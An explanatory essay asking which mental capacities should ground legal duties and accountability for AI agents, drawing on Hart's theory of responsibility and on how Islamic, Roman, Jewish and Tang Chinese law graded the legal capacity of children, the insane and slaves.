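# Which Cognitive Capacities Should Ground Accountability and Obligation for AI Agents

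## What are accountability, obligation and legal capacity?

An obligation, or duty, is a legal requirement to do something or to refrain from doing it. Accountability comes afterwards, when a person who has broken a duty or caused harm has to answer for it, perhaps by explaining what happened, paying for the damage or going to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes in the same way between prospective responsibility, such as the responsibilities of a role, and retrospective responsibility, where others judge someone for what she has done. Legal capacity is the standing to have rights and duties and, in its fuller sense, the power to exercise them through one's own conduct.

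Legal systems generally make accountability and obligation depend partly on a person's mind. A two-year-old who sets fire to a curtain commits no crime, and a man with advanced dementia cannot make a valid will. Judges and legislators worked out such rules for human beings, who start life helpless and mostly grow into competent adults. AI systems now make bookings, buy things and write to strangers with little supervision, all acts that have legal consequences when a person does them. Whether the existing tests of capacity are useful for such systems is an open question, and discussing it requires defining some terms first.

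### Four questions that people run together

"Is the AI responsible?" can mean at least four things:

1. Can the AI system owe a duty?
2. Must it pay for the harm it causes?
3. May anyone blame or punish it?
4. Does anyone owe it protection, for its own sake?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the next. For example, a company can owe compensation without being to blame. The philosopher Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* describes a company that did everything possible to make its product safe and still has to compensate the people injured by a defect. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on intent or carelessness.

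People can also be punished without being to blame, though this is harder to accept. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a legal system can make people answer for acts they never intended, and even punish children or people with mental impairments, and still function. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* (Šimo, 2025) summarizes his view and explains that morality allows this much less. So a court's ability to penalize an AI system would be weak evidence that the system deserved it.

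Protection is the question most often overlooked. In the strict sense, a protection is a limit on what others may do to an entity, set for that entity's benefit. A newborn has a great deal of protection and almost no obligations. A company has many duties, but nobody objects to dissolving it on the ground that it would suffer. Companies do have rights, but those rights serve shareholders, creditors and customers. Rights for AI systems could likewise serve other people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) points out that many reasons for giving future AI systems rights concern human safety, legal coherence and governance, and would hold whether or not the systems have any welfare. An AI system's right to own a fund that compensates its victims would be of this kind, and so would not be a protection.

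### Holding a right and exercising it

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, while legal persons that are not human, such as companies, are juristic persons. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle that consists of owning property, owing obligations, making contracts, suing and being sued (quoted in Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). Different kinds of person can have different bundles.

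Legal personality has never closely matched mental ability. Roman law denied slaves all legal rights and treated them as objects, although they could reason as well as their owners. OHCHR's *Legal capacity*, a background paper that the UN human rights office prepared for the drafting of the disability convention, cites both this example and "civil death", a penalty in earlier legal systems that took away a living adult's standing as a person before the law. A company, by contrast, is a legal person but has no mind apart from the minds of the people who run it.

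Among human beings, the law grades the capacity to exercise rights rather than the capacity to hold them. A baby in France who inherits a house owns it from the start. Tenants may owe the baby rent, and the baby may owe any debts. But the baby cannot validly sell the house, accept a payment or make one, so an adult has to do all that on the baby's behalf. French lawyers call the capacity to hold rights *capacité de jouissance* and the capacity to exercise them *capacité d'exercice*. OHCHR reports that modern French law recognises no general incapacity to hold rights, because imposing one would amount to taking away the individual's legal personality. The capacity to exercise rights depends on age and on being able to understand one's actions and their consequences. The requirements also vary with the act, so marrying, making a contract and bringing a lawsuit may each have their own. Adults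 can lose some of this capacity, and an adult who can no longer look after his own interests keeps his property but may need someone else to sell it. Islamic jurists make a comparable distinction between the capacity to hold rights and duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) and the capacity to act (*ahliyyat al-ada'*).

Exercising a right requires holding it, but many people hold rights that they cannot exercise.

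International human rights law contains the same distinction, partly by accident. In an early draft of Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the first paragraph protected everyone's juridical personality, and the second listed the people whose exercise of civil rights a state could restrict: minors, persons of unsound mind and certain convicts. The drafters could not agree on the list and dropped it. According to OHCHR, the remaining paragraph guarantees only that every human being is a subject of the law rather than an object of it, and leaves open what each person may legally do alone.

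### Hart's four senses of responsibility

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible". He illustrated them with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. Almost every sentence of the story contains the word, and its meaning keeps changing.

Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety before anything went wrong. Hart took "role" broadly. As Šimo notes, Hart would count the member of a walking party whose job is to look after the maps.

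Causal responsibility means only that something brought about a result. The captain insisted that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the wreck, and storms can be responsible in this sense because causing something does not require a mind. People can also cause harm without being at fault. Johnson imagines a driver who causes a crash when she runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. She may not be to blame for the crash.

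Liability-responsibility is exposure to legal consequences. A criminal court found the captain responsible for negligent conduct, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart put punishment and compensation under this heading, which is harmless for most purposes. For AI agents, however, this grouping obscures the difference between the second and third questions above, because a legal system may well need a source of compensation where it has no need for a culprit.

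Capacity-responsibility concerns the person rather than the deed. In Hart's example, the captain was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. Hart divided this capacity into three abilities: understanding what the rules require, reasoning about those requirements, and controlling one's conduct in line with one's decisions. *Responsibility without Consciousness* (Lacey, 2016) reduces them to two: a cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action, and a volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. It traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. Throughout the legal debate, "volition" means this capacity to direct one's behaviour, and using the term does not commit anyone to a theory of free will.

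On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy when she had the capacity, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. Without the capacity, wrongdoing and harm are not enough for blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), the legal philosopher John Gardner discusses an argument of Joel Feinberg's and gives the example of an infant, who can kill but cannot murder. Gardner's own account emphasizes the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, which need not be good but must be intelligible as a justification or an excuse. Babies cannot do this at all. Once children begin to ask why, and learn that others will ask them the same, they can answer for some of what they do, and for more of it as they come to understand more of the world. Mental illness may remove the ability for some actions and leave it intact for others. Capacity in this sense comes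 in degrees and can vary across a person's actions, which will matter for machines.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply Hart's scheme to AI. On their analysis, an AI system can be causally responsible for an event and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable, or be morally responsible. Their legal reason is that no legal system treats AI systems as persons, which a statute could change. Their moral reason is that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. This is a claim about what AI systems are like, and Porter and colleagues assume it for the purposes of their framework rather than testing it. They also leave out capacity-responsibility, the only one of Hart's four senses that names the abilities to test for, and presume it in human beings. That is reasonable for tracing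 who did what in an accident at sea, their worked example, but it leaves open whether an AI system could have those abilities.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction in between. It is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that a developer has trained on huge amounts of text and other data. A stored model does nothing until someone runs a copy of it, called an instance. An agent also needs instructions, a memory and tools. The instructions set the goal and the limits. The memory, often just a running record of the conversation plus some saved notes, carries information from one step to the next. The tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that executes code, let the model's output change something outside the model. The instance produces a request to use a tool,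 ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or someone stops it.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps (choose a place, find a hotel, stay within the budget), then goes online, books the flights and the room, and downloads the boarding passes. In July 2025 the Commission called this example simple and expected agents to start dealing with other agents. By late 2026 the strongest agents can often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a full day or longer, either alone or in large groups. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) refers to the "swarm-like nature" of the most advanced systems.

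The word "agent" causes confusion because it has different meanings in computing, law and philosophy, which Waltermann (2021) distinguishes in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*. In computing, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its environment to reach a goal. In law, an agent is a representative, such as a lawyer who negotiates a contract for a client. In philosophy, the word tends to mean a being capable of action in the sense that matters for responsibility. Calling a program an AI agent uses the computing sense and does not establish whether the program is an agent in the legal or philosophical sense.

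The other distinction is between a model and its instances. A human who acts is also the mind behind the act, but with AI agents the two may differ, because thousands of instances can run on one model at once, each with its own instructions and memory. This affects compensation. Claudio Zucca argues in a paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that a single defect in a shared model can cause harm across all the entities running on it at once, which defeats the usual method of pooling risk among many separate defendants.

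### Where the law stands now

No AI system is a legal person, so any legal liability for what it does falls on a person or a company. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission as saying that AI systems "can neither be sued or prosecuted". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, has the same premise and adds that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to AI in a range of contexts.

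Some American states have written the default into statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and in March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The AI company Anthropic, meanwhile, describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". The statutes are not findings about what AI systems can do. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states with such laws have also declared embryos to be people, though an embryo has no reason or volition.

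In most cases the default works, because some person or firm was careless, made a promise or sold a defective product. It works less well when nobody did any of these things. Waltermann explains that under German contract law, a software agent cannot be liable for a breach because it lacks the legal capacity to act. If the operator can show that it violated no contractual obligation of its own, the other party bears the loss.

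An AI agent is in roughly the opposite position to the baby who owns a house but cannot sell it. The agent may be able to carry out every step of a sale, but it cannot own anything. On the French analysis, it has no rights of its own to exercise, so any legal effect of its acts must come from someone else's rights.

A legislature could, in principle, change this. Waltermann argues that legal responsibility is a social construct and that lawmakers could attach it to AI systems whatever those systems are like inside. Hoel and Aguirre oppose giving AI personhood modelled on that of either humans or companies. If a legislature wanted the answer to depend on what an agent can do, as it does for children and for adults who lose their faculties, it would need a way to measure the agent's abilities. Human abilities tend to develop together and in roughly the same order, so the law can use age as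 a proxy for them, but AI abilities do not develop this way. The Law Commission repeated a saying among researchers that for AI the hard things are easy and the easy things hard, explaining that it may be relatively easy to build a system that solves complex mathematical problems at superhuman speed but incredibly difficult to build a robot that perceives and moves as well as a one-year-old. If the law grades human beings by reason, maturity and volition, how would those measures apply to an agent that has some of these capacities in combinations no child or adult has ever shown?

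## How does Islamic law grade the capacity to bear duties?

Classical Islamic law has an explicit theory of legal capacity, or *ahliyya*, an Arabic word that literally means fitness. Most of the theory comes from the Hanafis, one of the four Sunni schools of law. Alsawagh (2025), in *The Origin and Development of the Themes of Legal Capacity*, traces it to the jurist Abu Zayd al-Dabusi, who died around 1039. The earlier Hanafi works on legal theory that he checked do not discuss capacity. Al-Dabusi looked for principles that would explain his school's existing rulings on children and the insane. Al-Bazdawi and al-Sarakhsi refined his account later in the century, and most Hanafi writers since have kept to al-Bazdawi's outline. Some parts of the theory are odd because it had to fit those existing rulings.

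### Dhimma and the two capacities

Every human being has a *dhimma*, which works rather like an account that holds the person's rights and debts. English writers often translate it as "legal personality". Seedat (2013), in *Sex and the Legal Subject*, prefers "accountability" for the classical texts because the jurists gave the dhimma a religious origin. She translates a passage by Mulla Jiwan, a scholar in Mughal India who wrote a commentary on an older textbook by al-Nasafi. Jiwan derives the dhimma from a covenant in which all humanity, before anyone was born, acknowledged God as Lord and so accepted his laws. Al-Dabusi also appealed to human dignity, arguing that God gave human beings reason and a dhimma so that they could carry rights and duties.

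Having a dhimma requires no mental ability. Al-Dabusi argues this from the case of an infant who rolls onto someone's property and ruins it. The infant owes compensation, so the infant must have a dhimma for the debt to attach to.

The jurists distinguished two capacities. The capacity to hold rights and duties depends on the dhimma alone. The capacity to act depends on two abilities, which Jiwan describes as understanding a command through reason and carrying it out with the body. Each capacity has a deficient and a complete form.

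| | Rests on | Deficient form | Complete form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to hold rights and duties | Dhimma | The foetus, which can have rights but no duties | Everyone born alive |
| Capacity to act | Reason and bodily ability | The discerning child; the adult with partial mental deficiency | The sane adult |

Infants and the insane lack even deficient capacity to act. Omar (2006) explains in *The Concept of Impediments to Legal Capacity* that the Shafi'is require both puberty and reason for capacity to act, so a person has either full capacity or none.

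Nobody can see the moment when a person's reason matures, so the theory uses puberty as a proxy at its most important threshold. Jiwan admits that the lawgiver chose it for convenience, because that is when reason most often matures.

### One person, from the womb to adulthood

Suppose a merchant dies while his wife is pregnant with a girl, Maryam. In the womb Maryam can inherit from him, take a bequest and have a lineage, provided she is later born alive, but she cannot owe anything. Omar gives two reasons why her capacity is incomplete. She may not survive, and the jurists regard her as part of her mother until birth, so freeing an enslaved mother would also free her unborn child. The Hanafis count a baby as born once most of the body has emerged, while the other schools require the whole body to emerge. This difference decides whether a baby who dies during delivery has inherited, and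 so whether the baby's own heirs get anything.

At birth Maryam acquires the complete capacity to hold rights and duties. She owns her share of the estate. According to al-Dabusi, the jurists agree that the tithe and the land tax are due on her fields, but only some also charge her zakat, the annual alms on wealth. She owes the price of whatever her guardian buys for her, and she may owe maintenance to needy relatives. But her own words have no legal effect. Fauzi and Nurdin (2023), in *Inconsistencies in the Ḥanafī School's View of Children's Legal Competence*, report that in Hanafi law a child of this age cannot accept even a gift for herself, even with her guardian's permission. Nobody may punish her, even mildly.

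Maryam reaches discernment (*tamyiz*), the ability to tell benefit from harm, at around seven. Mahmood (2025), in *The Legally Accountable Person*, gives a practical sign of it: the child understands that selling a thing transfers it to someone else and that buying a thing acquires it. Seven is only the usual age. Yacoob, in *Beyond the Binary*, stresses that the jurists defined the stages of childhood by the reasoning a child could demonstrate, not by her age. Maryam's prayers and fasts now count as valid, although she has no duty to perform them. If she commits a crime, a judge may order discretionary discipline, but he still may not impose retaliation or the fixed penalties that scripture sets for certain offences.

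She can also make some transactions. Al-Bazdawi sorted these into three classes, and later Hanafis adopted his scheme:

- Purely beneficial acts, such as accepting a gift or alms, are valid without anyone's permission.
- Purely harmful acts, such as giving her property away, are invalid even if her guardian agrees. For a boy whose guardian has married him off, divorce belongs here too.
- Acts that might turn out either way, such as buying, selling and renting, are valid only with the guardian's approval.

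The jurists classify acts by type, not by the terms of the individual bargain, so even a sale at a very good price needs approval.

Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the rival school, presumed instead that a child's words had no effect unless they brought her a benefit that no guardian could obtain for her. He therefore accepted a child's will, and her choice of which parent to live with, but not her purchases, since a guardian can buy things for her. Al-Bazdawi and al-Sarakhsi thought this perverse, because a will gives property away while a purchase may well profit the buyer. Al-Dabusi objected on moral grounds. He argued that valid speech distinguishes human beings from animals, and that treating someone's words as void is among the worst ways to diminish a person, which a jurist may do only to protect the speaker.

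Deficient capacity made a minor harder to cheat in the market, but in practice guardianship did not always protect her. It also meant that jurists allowed her father, and in Hanafi law other guardians too, to marry her off without her consent. They justified the father's wider powers by his presumed compassion, but Yacoob cites court cases in which fathers took their daughters' dowers for themselves. Hanafi law let Maryam cancel such a marriage at puberty only if someone other than her father or paternal grandfather had arranged it.

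Puberty brings the complete capacity to act. Jurists determine puberty by physical signs or, if these do not appear, by age. Most set the age at fifteen, but Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set it at seventeen for girls and eighteen for boys. Maryam now has to pray and fast. She faces the full penalties for any crimes she commits, and in Hanafi law she can contract her own marriage.

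An orphan who has reached puberty might still not receive her property. Verse 4:6 of the Qur'an tells guardians to test orphans until they reach marriageable age, and to hand over their property if they then find sound judgment (*rushd*) in them. Besides puberty, then, the verse requires good sense with property, and the guardian has to look for evidence of it. The Hanafis let him do this by allowing a discerning child to buy and sell under his supervision, which gives her experience and shows him how she handles property.

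A young woman who has reached puberty but squanders her money owes prayers and can be executed for murder, yet she does not control her inheritance. The restriction on her dealings is called interdiction (*hajr*). Jurists disagreed about its limits. Abu Hanifa would withhold a spendthrift's property only until the age of twenty-five, and he refused to interdict a free, sane adult for wasteful spending. His two leading students and most jurists of the other schools allowed such interdiction.

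### Why an infant pays and who else may have to

According to a well-known report, the Prophet said that "the pen is lifted" from the child until maturity, the insane person until recovery and the sleeper until waking. The pen records a person's deeds. Fauzi and Nurdin take the report to mean that children bear no legal burdens of any kind, and they accuse the Hanafis of inconsistency for making infants pay for damage. They argue that if legal burdens require a rational mind, a child without one cannot owe anything.

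The classical jurists had seen this difficulty and gave two answers. Al-Dabusi separated owing something from having to perform it. Debts and duties arise from causes, such as the hour of prayer arriving or a jar breaking. These causes affect an infant's dhimma exactly as they do an adult's, without any knowledge or choice on her part. Performance, however, requires her to know what she must do and be able to do it. On this view, an infant can in principle bear every kind of obligation, but the law excuses her from most to spare her hardship.

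Al-Bazdawi and al-Sarakhsi held that a duty arises only if it can achieve its purpose. Worship is meant to test a person, and punishment to give her what she deserves. A baby cannot be tested or deserve punishment, and her guardian cannot pray on her behalf, so she owes no worship and faces no punishment. She does owe compensation, because its purpose is for the victim to receive money, and a guardian's payment achieves that as well as her own would. The same reasoning applies to maintenance for relatives, since money from her guardian can feed them.

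This seems a good answer to Fauzi and Nurdin, whose objection works only if every obligation needs a mind for the same reason. To apply al-Bazdawi's approach to AI agents, we would ask what each duty is for and whether the agent could fulfil that purpose. A duty to pay compensation would need a fund and someone to pay it out, while a duty whose whole purpose is for the bearer to understand and obey would need much more. But the approach presupposes a dhimma, and Omar notes that the jurists' definitions confine capacity to human beings. Muslim scholars today disagree about whether capacity can be extended to AI.

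Fauzi and Nurdin's second complaint is harder to dismiss. They say that the line between beneficial and harmful acts is subjective, since a gift may be wasted if the child never uses it. A gift may also create expenses, as a horse does because it must be fed. Classifying acts by type gives the jurists a stable rule but gets some individual cases wrong. Fauzi and Nurdin would prefer a fixed age of physical and mental maturity, which would be clearer but would remove the part of the scheme that depends on what the particular child understands.

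Who pays for harm a child causes depends on the kind of harm and the school of law. A child who damages property pays for it out of her own money. Under the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s that put Hanafi law into numbered articles, a child without money pays once she has some, and her guardian does not owe the sum himself. Some Maliki jurists exempted infants too young to understand anything.

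For death and bodily injury the law sets blood money (*diya*), and here the schools divide:

| School | If a child kills deliberately | Smallest share of full blood money that the kin group pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Counts as an accident; the kin group pays | One twentieth |
| Maliki and Hanbali | Counts as an accident; the kin group pays | One third |
| Shafi'i (prevailing view) | A discerning child can intend to kill; she pays from her own property | No minimum |

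The kin group, or *'aqila*, is the relatives who share such debts. Below the minimum, the person who did the harm pays. Fauzi and Nurdin attribute the one-third threshold to the Hanafis, but it is normally attributed to the Malikis and Hanbalis. No school permits executing the child. The schools disagree about whether her intention counts, which affects who pays but does not make her punishable.

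### What removes or reduces capacity

An adult can lose all or part of their capacity through what the jurists call impediments. Secondary accounts disagree about how many there are, and Seedat's own figures vary. Her abstract gives nineteen, and her text gives seven, eight or nine acquired impediments in different places. The passage she translates from Jiwan lists eleven natural and seven acquired impediments, and Alsawagh's list from al-Bazdawi, who wrote some six centuries earlier, has the same eighteen. The figure of nineteen may come from counting al-Bazdawi's two kinds of coercion separately.

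The natural impediments, literally "heavenly" ones, arise without the person's choice: minority, insanity, partial mental deficiency, forgetfulness, sleep, unconsciousness, slavery, illness, menstruation, bleeding after childbirth, and death. The acquired ones are ignorance, drunkenness, jest, travel, prodigality, error, and coercion. Their effects vary widely. Death permanently ends a person's capacity to act, while travel only lightens some religious duties. Jest can invalidate a sale but not a marriage. Yacoob recounts how an early Muslim, al-Musayyib, visited his cousin and offered his newborn daughter as a bride for her son. She accepted. About an hour later he said he had been joking, but the Prophet's companion Ibn Mas'ud held him to it.

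Insanity removes the capacity to act altogether. An insane man keeps his property and can inherit more, but he cannot sell, and no court may punish him for what he did while insane. He also keeps the rights that come with being human, al-Nouri writes in *Madness Impact Upon Verbal and Actual acts in Islamic Shareea*. He must still pay for what he breaks, so al-Nouri's further claim that his duties lapse because the mind is missing is too general. The jurists also distinguished continuous insanity from intermittent insanity, in which a person's acts count during lucid periods.

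The old categories do not fit modern psychiatry neatly. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists that belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, addressed the problem in Jeddah in February 2023 with *Resolution No. 249 (11/25) concerning the Effects of Modern Mental Illnesses*, and again in Doha in May 2025 with *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude*. The Doha resolution defines capacity as a person's competence to bear rights and obligations, together with the validity of the person's actions, and divides it into two types, as the classical jurists did. If that division holds, a diagnosis can affect only a patient's capacity to act, not the capacity to own and to owe. Under the classical logic, the capacity to act would depend on the person's understanding at the time rather than on the name of the illness. Someone with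 an anxiety disorder may fully understand a lease, while someone in a psychotic episode may not understand it until the episode passes.

Partial mental deficiency (*'atah*) is the clearest case of the jurists grading by ability and ignoring age. Jiwan describes an adult with this condition as having a complete body but a weak mind, and treats him like a discerning child. Under the three classes of transactions, he can accept a gift, cannot give away his house, and needs his guardian's approval to rent it out.

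Error leaves capacity intact. The standard example is a hunter who shoots at what he takes for an animal and kills a man. He had reason and meant to shoot, but did not mean to kill a person. He is exempt from retaliation, but he must perform an act of atonement and his kin group owes blood money. If he hits someone's sheep instead, he pays for it himself.

Accounts differ on drunkenness. Mahmood groups the intoxicated with the insane as people whom the law exempts from direct duty. The Hanafi theorists were harsher when the drinking was itself a sin. They held the drunkard to his duties and to most of what he said, including a divorce, reasoning that a man should not gain an excuse from his own wrongdoing. If he had become drunk innocently, for instance from a medicine, they treated him like someone who had fainted. The Hanafis were thus evidently considering how the impairment came about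 as well as the person's capacity.

Coercion seems out of place in the list, because a woman who signs a contract at knifepoint understands what she is doing but does not freely consent. Al-Dabusi grouped coercion with forgetfulness and error, as cases in which the ability is present but the act is not properly the person's own. Omar points out that Egyptian law treats duress as a defect of the will and not as a matter of capacity, which seems tidier. Al-Bazdawi's two kinds of coercion differ in whether the threat leaves the victim any real alternative, and a threat of death leaves none. If someone forces Maryam to burn down a shop by threatening to kill her, Hanafi law makes that person pay for the damage.

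### Whether reason alone creates duties

All these jurists agreed that a person who lacks reason has no duties to perform. They disagreed about whether reason alone is enough, and they usually tested this by asking whether someone whom no prophet's message had ever reached must believe in God.

The Mu'tazila, a rationalist school of theology, held that reason by itself makes belief obligatory. Their opponents, the Ash'aris, held that there are no obligations before revelation, however clever the person. The Hanafis mostly followed a third school, the Maturidis. Al-Bazdawi compared reason to the sun lighting up a road for a traveller, since reason makes a person fit to bear duties but cannot impose them.

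Under the Maturidi position in al-Nasafi's textbook, a man whom the message has not reached has an excuse if he has had no time to reflect. He loses that excuse once God has given him experience and enough time to consider the consequences. Some jurists proposed three days, by analogy with the time they allowed an apostate to reconsider, but Jiwan found the proof weak because people differ in how quickly they work things out. He conceded that in practice his school stood close to the Mu'tazila.

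Even without the theology, a secular lawmaker has to decide whether the capacity to understand a duty is enough to create it. If the Mu'tazila are right, a being that can grasp the reasons for a duty already has that duty. On the other two views, the capacity to understand only qualifies a being for duties that some authority must still impose. Most modern legal systems work this way, so showing that an AI agent understands a rule would not by itself bind the agent to it.

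### Whose reason counts

Jiwan begins his discussion of reason by dividing it into grades. He ranks prophets and saints highest, then scholars and the wise, then common people and nobles, and finally rural people and women. This grading does not appear in al-Nasafi's text. Jiwan added it, and Seedat observes that he offers no legal argument for it.

Seedat reads the list as a ranking of social authority presented as a ranking of minds. Jiwan, a scholar who had taught the emperor Aurangzeb, put scholars above rulers and even the populace above the nobility, which may reflect how he thought politics ought to work. Countryfolk and women both lived away from the places where men like him exercised influence. Seedat also notes that Mughal women held considerable political power from inside the harem, so the list was not even a reliable guide to who had authority.

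The ranking has surprisingly little effect on the doctrine that follows. The eighteen impediments include menstruation but not being a woman. Deficient capacity would be the obvious place to mention women's supposedly weaker reason, but Jiwan and al-Nasafi's examples are the child and the adult with a mental deficiency. Seedat argues that the classical law still treated women unequally, because marriage operated as an impediment that the jurists never listed. A husband alone owned the marriage tie and could restrict his wife's movements. Seedat adds that some modern writers have gone further than the classical theorists and assign women an explicitly "imperfect" capacity.

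Yacoob doubts that gender was the main dividing line. A free adult woman had to consent to her marriage, while a guardian could compel a free boy to marry and an owner could compel an enslaved woman. Status came from several hierarchies at once, including age, slavery, lineage and class. Kecia Ali, whose work Yacoob discusses, replies in effect that these hierarchies are not like gender, because a child grows up and an owner may free a slave, but being a woman is permanent. Ali's point is strong, and it is compatible with Yacoob's description of how the hierarchies combined.

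Slavery shows the problem even more clearly. It is listed among the "heavenly" impediments, between unconsciousness and illness, as if it impaired a person's faculties. Al-Dabusi had more candidly classed slavery as an incapacity that exists only in law.

According to Yacoob, the historian Baber Johansen found that commercial exchange was open to everyone whom the jurists thought rational, but marriage and similar dealings depended on a person's position by religion, gender, kinship, generation and freedom. In the market, the jurists mostly applied their stated test, and a guardian who wanted to know whether Maryam had sound judgment could let her trade and watch the results. Jiwan's ranking placed her at the bottom without requiring any such evidence.

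## How do other legal traditions grade capacity?

Hanafi jurists set a fixed threshold at puberty but also considered what the individual understood. Roman, Jewish, Chinese, German and English lawmakers used the same few criteria: age, a medical condition, or an examination of the individual. They disagreed more about who should bear the loss when someone without capacity does harm.

### Roman children and Roman slaves

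Roman jurists called a small child *infans*, literally someone who cannot speak, and later law ended infancy at seven. Childhood ended at puberty, which meant twelve for girls. Some jurists wanted to establish a boy's puberty by inspecting his body, but the emperor Justinian thought this indecent and settled on fourteen.

In Roman law, an infant could not perform any legal act. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of 533 that also had the force of law, an older child with a guardian could improve his position on his own but needed the guardian's authority to make it worse. If he sold a horse without that authority, the sale bound the buyer but not the child. Young adults could still ask a magistrate to undo a bad bargain until they turned twenty-five.

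Under Roman law, a child who stole was liable if he was close to puberty and understood that he was doing wrong. The jurist Ulpian took much the same view of damage to property. He excused infants and the insane altogether, which left the victim to bear the loss, and compared the harm they did to that done by a tile falling off a roof. Al-Dabusi, by contrast, held that an infant had to pay for what it ruined. When a governor asked Marcus Aurelius about a man who had killed his mother while insane, the emperor replied that the madness was punishment enough. He still wanted the man kept under close guard, in chains if necessary, to protect both him and his neighbours.

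An adult slave could pass any of these tests, but he was himself property, so he could own nothing, and nobody could sue him on a contract. Owners nevertheless wanted slaves to run shops and lend money, so an owner would set aside a fund, the *peculium*, which the slave managed but the owner owned. An unpaid creditor could sue the owner, but only for up to the value of the fund minus whatever the slave owed the owner.

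In an example from the *Institutes*, a slave borrows ten gold pieces, pays five to one of his owner's creditors and spends the other five. The owner owes the lender the first five in full, because he benefited from them, and the other five only as far as the peculium can cover them. An owner who had ordered the transaction, or had put the slave in charge of a business, owed the whole debt. If the slave stole or broke something, the owner could pay or hand over the slave.

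Courts also punished slaves for crimes, often more harshly than free people. Slaves therefore bore the burdens of competent adults with almost none of the protections. No one had to assess a slave's mind for the peculium to work, which is partly why some legal scholars have proposed a similar fund for AI agents.

### Exemption and delay in Jewish law

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, groups together the deaf-mute, the mentally incapable person (*shoteh*) and the minor. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 4* calls it bad luck to run into any of them, because anyone who injures them pays, but they pay nothing for the injuries they cause. Slaves and married women also pay nothing at the time, but they must pay later if the slave gains freedom or the woman divorces. The commentator Bartenura explains that they were liable from the start but had no money available.

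The Mishnah's Hebrew text gives no reason for exempting the deaf-mute, the shoteh (insane person) and the minor, but the English translation adds that they lack awareness. Maimonides gives a similar reason in his twelfth-century code. He says that they owe nothing, even after the child grows up or the insane person recovers, because they lacked understanding when they did the harm. Jewish law thus delays payment for people who lack money but imposes no debt on those who lacked understanding. Hanafi law treats a child as the Mishnah treats a slave, requiring her to pay once she has money.

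This leaves some victims without compensation. Under a rule in Posen Library's *Mishnah Nezikin (Damages)*, someone who causes a fire through a deaf person, a mentally incompetent person or a minor is liable under the law of heaven, but human courts cannot make him pay. The person he used does not pay either.

The Mishnah is more practical about animals. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4*, if an ox belonging to a minor gores another ox, the court appoints a steward and warns him about the ox, because the minor could not understand a warning. The ox then counts as forewarned, the status that normally makes an owner pay in full for the next goring.

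The rabbis also had to decide who was a shoteh. Sefaria's *Disability in Jewish Texts* quotes three signs from the Talmud: going out alone at night, sleeping in a cemetery and tearing one's clothes. Rav Huna required all three at once, while Rabbi Yohanan thought one was enough. The Talmud notes that each sign might have an innocent explanation, since a man who tears his clothes, for example, may just be lost in thought.

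For small purchases, the rabbis looked at the individual child. The Mishnah lets young children buy and sell movable goods, and later rabbis suggested minimum ages from about six to ten. The Talmud reconciles these figures by explaining that the minimum age depends on how sharp the child is.

### Mercy in the Tang Code

The Tang Code of 653 is the oldest Chinese code to survive complete. Its article on the old, the young and the disabled passed into later codes with few changes, according to Jing Fenghua (2017), in *“矜弱”的逻辑* (the title means "the logic of pitying the weak"). The version from the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1912, has three bands:

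- People aged seven or under, or ninety or over, receive no punishment even for a capital crime.
- For people aged eight to ten or in their eighties, and for the gravely disabled, officials petition the emperor if a killing carries the death penalty. These people pay a sum instead of being punished for theft or wounding, and go free for anything else.
- People aged eleven to fifteen or in their seventies, and the less severely disabled, can pay instead of serving a sentence of exile or anything lighter.

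If someone else put them up to the crime, the court punishes the instigator, and whoever received stolen goods has to repay their value. This closes the gap the Mishnah left in the case of the fire.

Jing argues that the age bands rest on pity for the weak rather than on a theory of how the mind develops, and the disability classes support him. Geoffrey MacCormack explains in *On the Pre-Tang Development of the Law of ‘Treason’* that Tang law classed the totally blind, people who had lost the use of two limbs, and the insane together as gravely disabled. A test of reason would be unlikely to group the blind with the insane. Chen and Gao, in *Are The Ten Abominations Redeemable*, likewise sort the Tang rules on paying to avoid punishment by social status, bodily condition and the facts of the offence.

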